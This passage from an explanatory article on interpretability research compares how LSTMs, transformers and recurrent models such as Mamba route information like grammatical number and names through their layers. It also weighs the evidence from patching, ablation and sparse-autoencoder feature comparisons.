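These figures do not show which network's influence is more concentrated, because the two studies measured it differently. The LSTM study divided the leading path's influence by the sum of all positive influence. That requires listing every path, so the BERT study instead divided a pattern's influence by the word's total influence, after positive and negative paths had cancelled. In the small network above, the positive paths add up to 14 and all the paths add up to 11. The path the search found would have a share of 4/14 (0.29) by the first measure and 4/11 (0.36) by the second.

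The two studies also used different baselines. The LSTM study started from a number-neutral subject, which isolates the effect of number. The BERT study started from the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. The influences it measured therefore include everything that distinguishes the subject from an unknown word, such as being a noun.

The two ablation tests differ in what they keep and how they replace the rest. The LSTM test kept one fixed path from the subject for every sentence of a given type and replaced the rest of the network with average values. The BERT test chose new patterns for each sentence, kept those of several words, and set everything else to zero. BERT could therefore score higher because its patterns were chosen for each sentence and covered several words, or lower because zeros are more disruptive than averages. The models were also trained differently,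 and BERT can read the words after the verb.

Some differences between the explanations come from how the networks work. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number through its memory at every word before the verb. A transformer can leave the number at the subject's position and retrieve it when needed, so the distance between subject and verb doesn't add steps to the path. A distracting noun can alter the number stored in an LSTM, while in a transformer it can also lead an attention head to read the wrong position.

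Researchers also have more reason to describe a path in terms of single units in an LSTM than in an attention model. Each LSTM memory cell passes its value directly only to itself, so the same unit can carry grammatical number from one word to the next. In an attention model, a skip connection copies a whole vector from one layer to the next. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we have no reason to expect grammatical number to stay in one coordinate.

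### How Mamba combines both designs

Modern recurrent models make the contrast less sharp. Mamba has a recurrent memory, as an LSTM does, and many layers connected by a residual stream, as a transformer does. Its basic equations, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out in full, are

*h*ₜ = exp(−Δₜ*α*) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ,

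*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ · *h*ₜ + *Dx*ₜ.

Here *x* is the input to one channel of a layer, *h* is that channel's state (a short list of numbers) and *y* is its output. Training fixes *D* and the positive constants *α*, while Δ, *B* and *C* change with the input. The step size Δ controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added, which an LSTM does with two separate gates. If *α* is 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds very little new information, while a step size of 3 keeps only 5% and adds far more.

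Unlike an LSTM's gates, these quantities do not depend on the layer's previous state. If we hold the inputs to a layer fixed, each number in its state affects only itself at the next token. An old output therefore cannot change a new memory value through the layer's gates, as it can in an LSTM, so influence through the state of one layer is much simpler to follow. Influence can still reach later gates through higher layers.

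Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the previous few before anything enters the state. RWKV, another recurrent model, alternates between two kinds of blocks. One kind mixes information across tokens using a form of attention with a fixed-size memory, and the other resembles a transformer's MLP.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three transformer interpretability tools on recurrent networks, and most of them worked. One tool changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. With this tool, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Paulo and colleagues could also steer Mamba and RWKV through their recurrent states, which transformers don't have. However, all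 three tools can read or change the residual stream, which these architectures share, so their success doesn't show that the models use similar units or paths.

### Following a name through Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced a path in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used a three-name version of the earlier "Mary and John" task, in which two people give something to the third and the model has to name the recipient. The model named the correct person about 96% of the time.

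The first step was to look for the layers that move useful information between tokens. The procedure blocked this movement in every layer by supplying activations from a prompt with a different answer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. It always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of them.

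Further patching showed that in layer 39 the convolution shifts each name one position forward, the state holds it, and the layer outputs the answer at the last token. To test this account, the researchers averaged the vectors that entered the state one token after each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found a similar route for repeated text. If a passage contains A followed by B, and A appears again, a model often predicts B. Transformers usually do this through a two-step procedure called induction. One attention head attaches information about A to the position of B, and a second finds a position with A attached and copies B from it.

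Wang and colleagues ran a smaller, 24-layer Mamba on passages with different second words and patched one layer's state at a time. Patching layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 on average, depending on the distance between the two As. Patching layer 20, the next most consistent layer, lowered it by 0.7 to 2. Information about both A and B entered the state of layer 17 one token after B, because the convolution had combined them there. Mamba thus performs the same two steps as the transformer, but uses a convolution for the first and a recurrent state for the second. The researchers don't know why Mamba stores the information one token late.

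### Similar answers from different routes

Two models can compute the same answers in different ways. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read 32 pairs of symbols and then recall the partner of a given symbol. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 C" is 3. They call the first C the key, 3 the value and the final C the query.

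They replaced the key with another symbol, then restored the original activations at one position, just before the second layer. If restoring the value's position brings back the answer, the first layer must already have attached the key to its value. If restoring the query's position does so, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer for the widest models, including DeltaNet, another recurrent design:

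| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The attention model uses one layer to link the key-value pair and the next to retrieve the answer, while Mamba does both in its first layer. In that layer, Arora and colleagues found that the convolution usually moved information about a key to the *next* key, which comes one token after the first key's value. This matches the delay in the two larger Mamba models. Without the convolution, Mamba couldn't learn the task.

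But the same kind of network can learn different pathways for different tasks. Arora and colleagues also trained models on a task where the related symbols could be some distance apart. A Mamba model without convolutions reached 93.4% on this task and, like the attention model, stored the link at the value's position.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found more similarity in large pretrained models. When Llama and Mamba-based models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, some heads gather the content of each option at its last token, and others combine these summaries to choose the letter. (For Mamba, a "head" is a part of the layer that mixes information across tokens.) The recurrent models needed more heads to do this well, because they are less able to shift sharply from one token to another.

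In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing one gathering head cut accuracy from 66% to 24%, about the level of guessing, but hardly changed accuracy on general knowledge tests. The researchers had already removed the other 31 heads in that layer, so the result doesn't show that the head is irreplaceable in the complete model.

Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to differences in models and tasks, since Arora's group trained networks of up to three layers on artificial data. The level of description may also matter, because "gather, then combine" can describe two models that store the gathered information in different places. In models that mix recurrent layers with a few attention layers, Bick and colleagues found that attention took over the combining step, so the architecture influenced which layers did the combining even where the overall procedure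 was similar.

### Single units in Mamba

The evidence for individual units in Mamba is less clear. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) looked for channels with an unusually large step size at the marker that begins a text, since each channel in the original Mamba has its own step size. In a model with 130 million parameters, setting the gates of these selective channels to zero raised prediction error near the start of the text by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to random channels. The selective channels made up about 19% of the total, so the result concerns a large population rather than a few units that resemble number units.

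In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share one step size. In the largest version they tested, Jiang and Zhang found 254 selective heads, chosen by their response to one marker. Ablating another set of 254 heads did at least as much damage, though the two sets had only 13 heads in common. The selective heads mattered, because removing them reduced success at finding a fact in a long text from 30 out of 30 to zero, but the selection method did not identify a unique circuit.

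These heads affected the model's predictions mainly through their output, rather than through the step sizes used to identify them. Suppressing their output changed the prediction error by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, while adjusting their step sizes changed it by at most 0.16 nats. A path explanation has to include both the heads' output and their step sizes.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), by Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, argues that a small part of Mamba's activations carries much of its information. When they disrupted activations sensitive to the step size, prediction got worse for all nine kinds of fact they tested. A corresponding test on GPT-2 small made prediction worse for only two. But their selection procedure classed 668 of Mamba's 768 activation subspaces (87%) as sensitive. The results therefore support the claim that the step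 size matters, but not that the information passes through only a few units.

### Do units or paths match better across architectures?

Wang and colleagues looked for the Mamba unit most strongly correlated with each MLP neuron in Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, and found almost no similarity between individual units. This is partly because Mamba has no exact counterpart to an MLP neuron, which makes it hard to choose what to compare.

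Learned features match much better. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia and Mamba. Over a million tokens, each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore reduced the match only slightly more than changing the seed did. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar results.

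The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one particular token. Two models that process the same text can easily share such features, even if they use them differently later. More complex features usually had lower correlations, even when they seemed to have the same theme. The average correlation of 0.74 is therefore good evidence of similar responses to the input, but weaker evidence of similar computation.

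A more recent claim of near-total agreement is much less convincing. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of 12,288 Mamba features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A score above 0.35 counted as aligned, and the highest score was only 0.41.

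Scores in this range don't require any shared meaning. If two features are each active on a random fraction *p* of tokens, their expected Jaccard similarity is about

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.55, this gives 0.38. Real features may be active much less often, in which case 0.38 would be more impressive. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their thresholds from the observed scores and acknowledge that comparisons with random pairs are still needed. Without them, we can conclude little from the 99.98% figure.

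Pathways in attention models and recurrent networks are more alike in their general steps than in their details. Both kinds of model can link neighbouring tokens and use one to retrieve the other, but the link may be at a different position, and a convolution may replace an attention head. No one has yet measured this similarity in a way that can be compared with the 0.74 for features. Wang and colleagues describe their own circuit comparison as qualitative.

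For now, the best-supported similarity between architectures is in their learned features, while their paths show more about how the models differ. The Mamba studies above used names, repeated symbols and other tasks, so they don't show how Mamba handles agreement. It could hold the subject's number in its state until the verb, as the LSTM does, or combine several shorter routes across its layers. Tracing "The keys to the cabinet" through Mamba and a transformer with the same training data, baseline and ablation method would be a much fairer comparison than the one between the LSTM and BERT.
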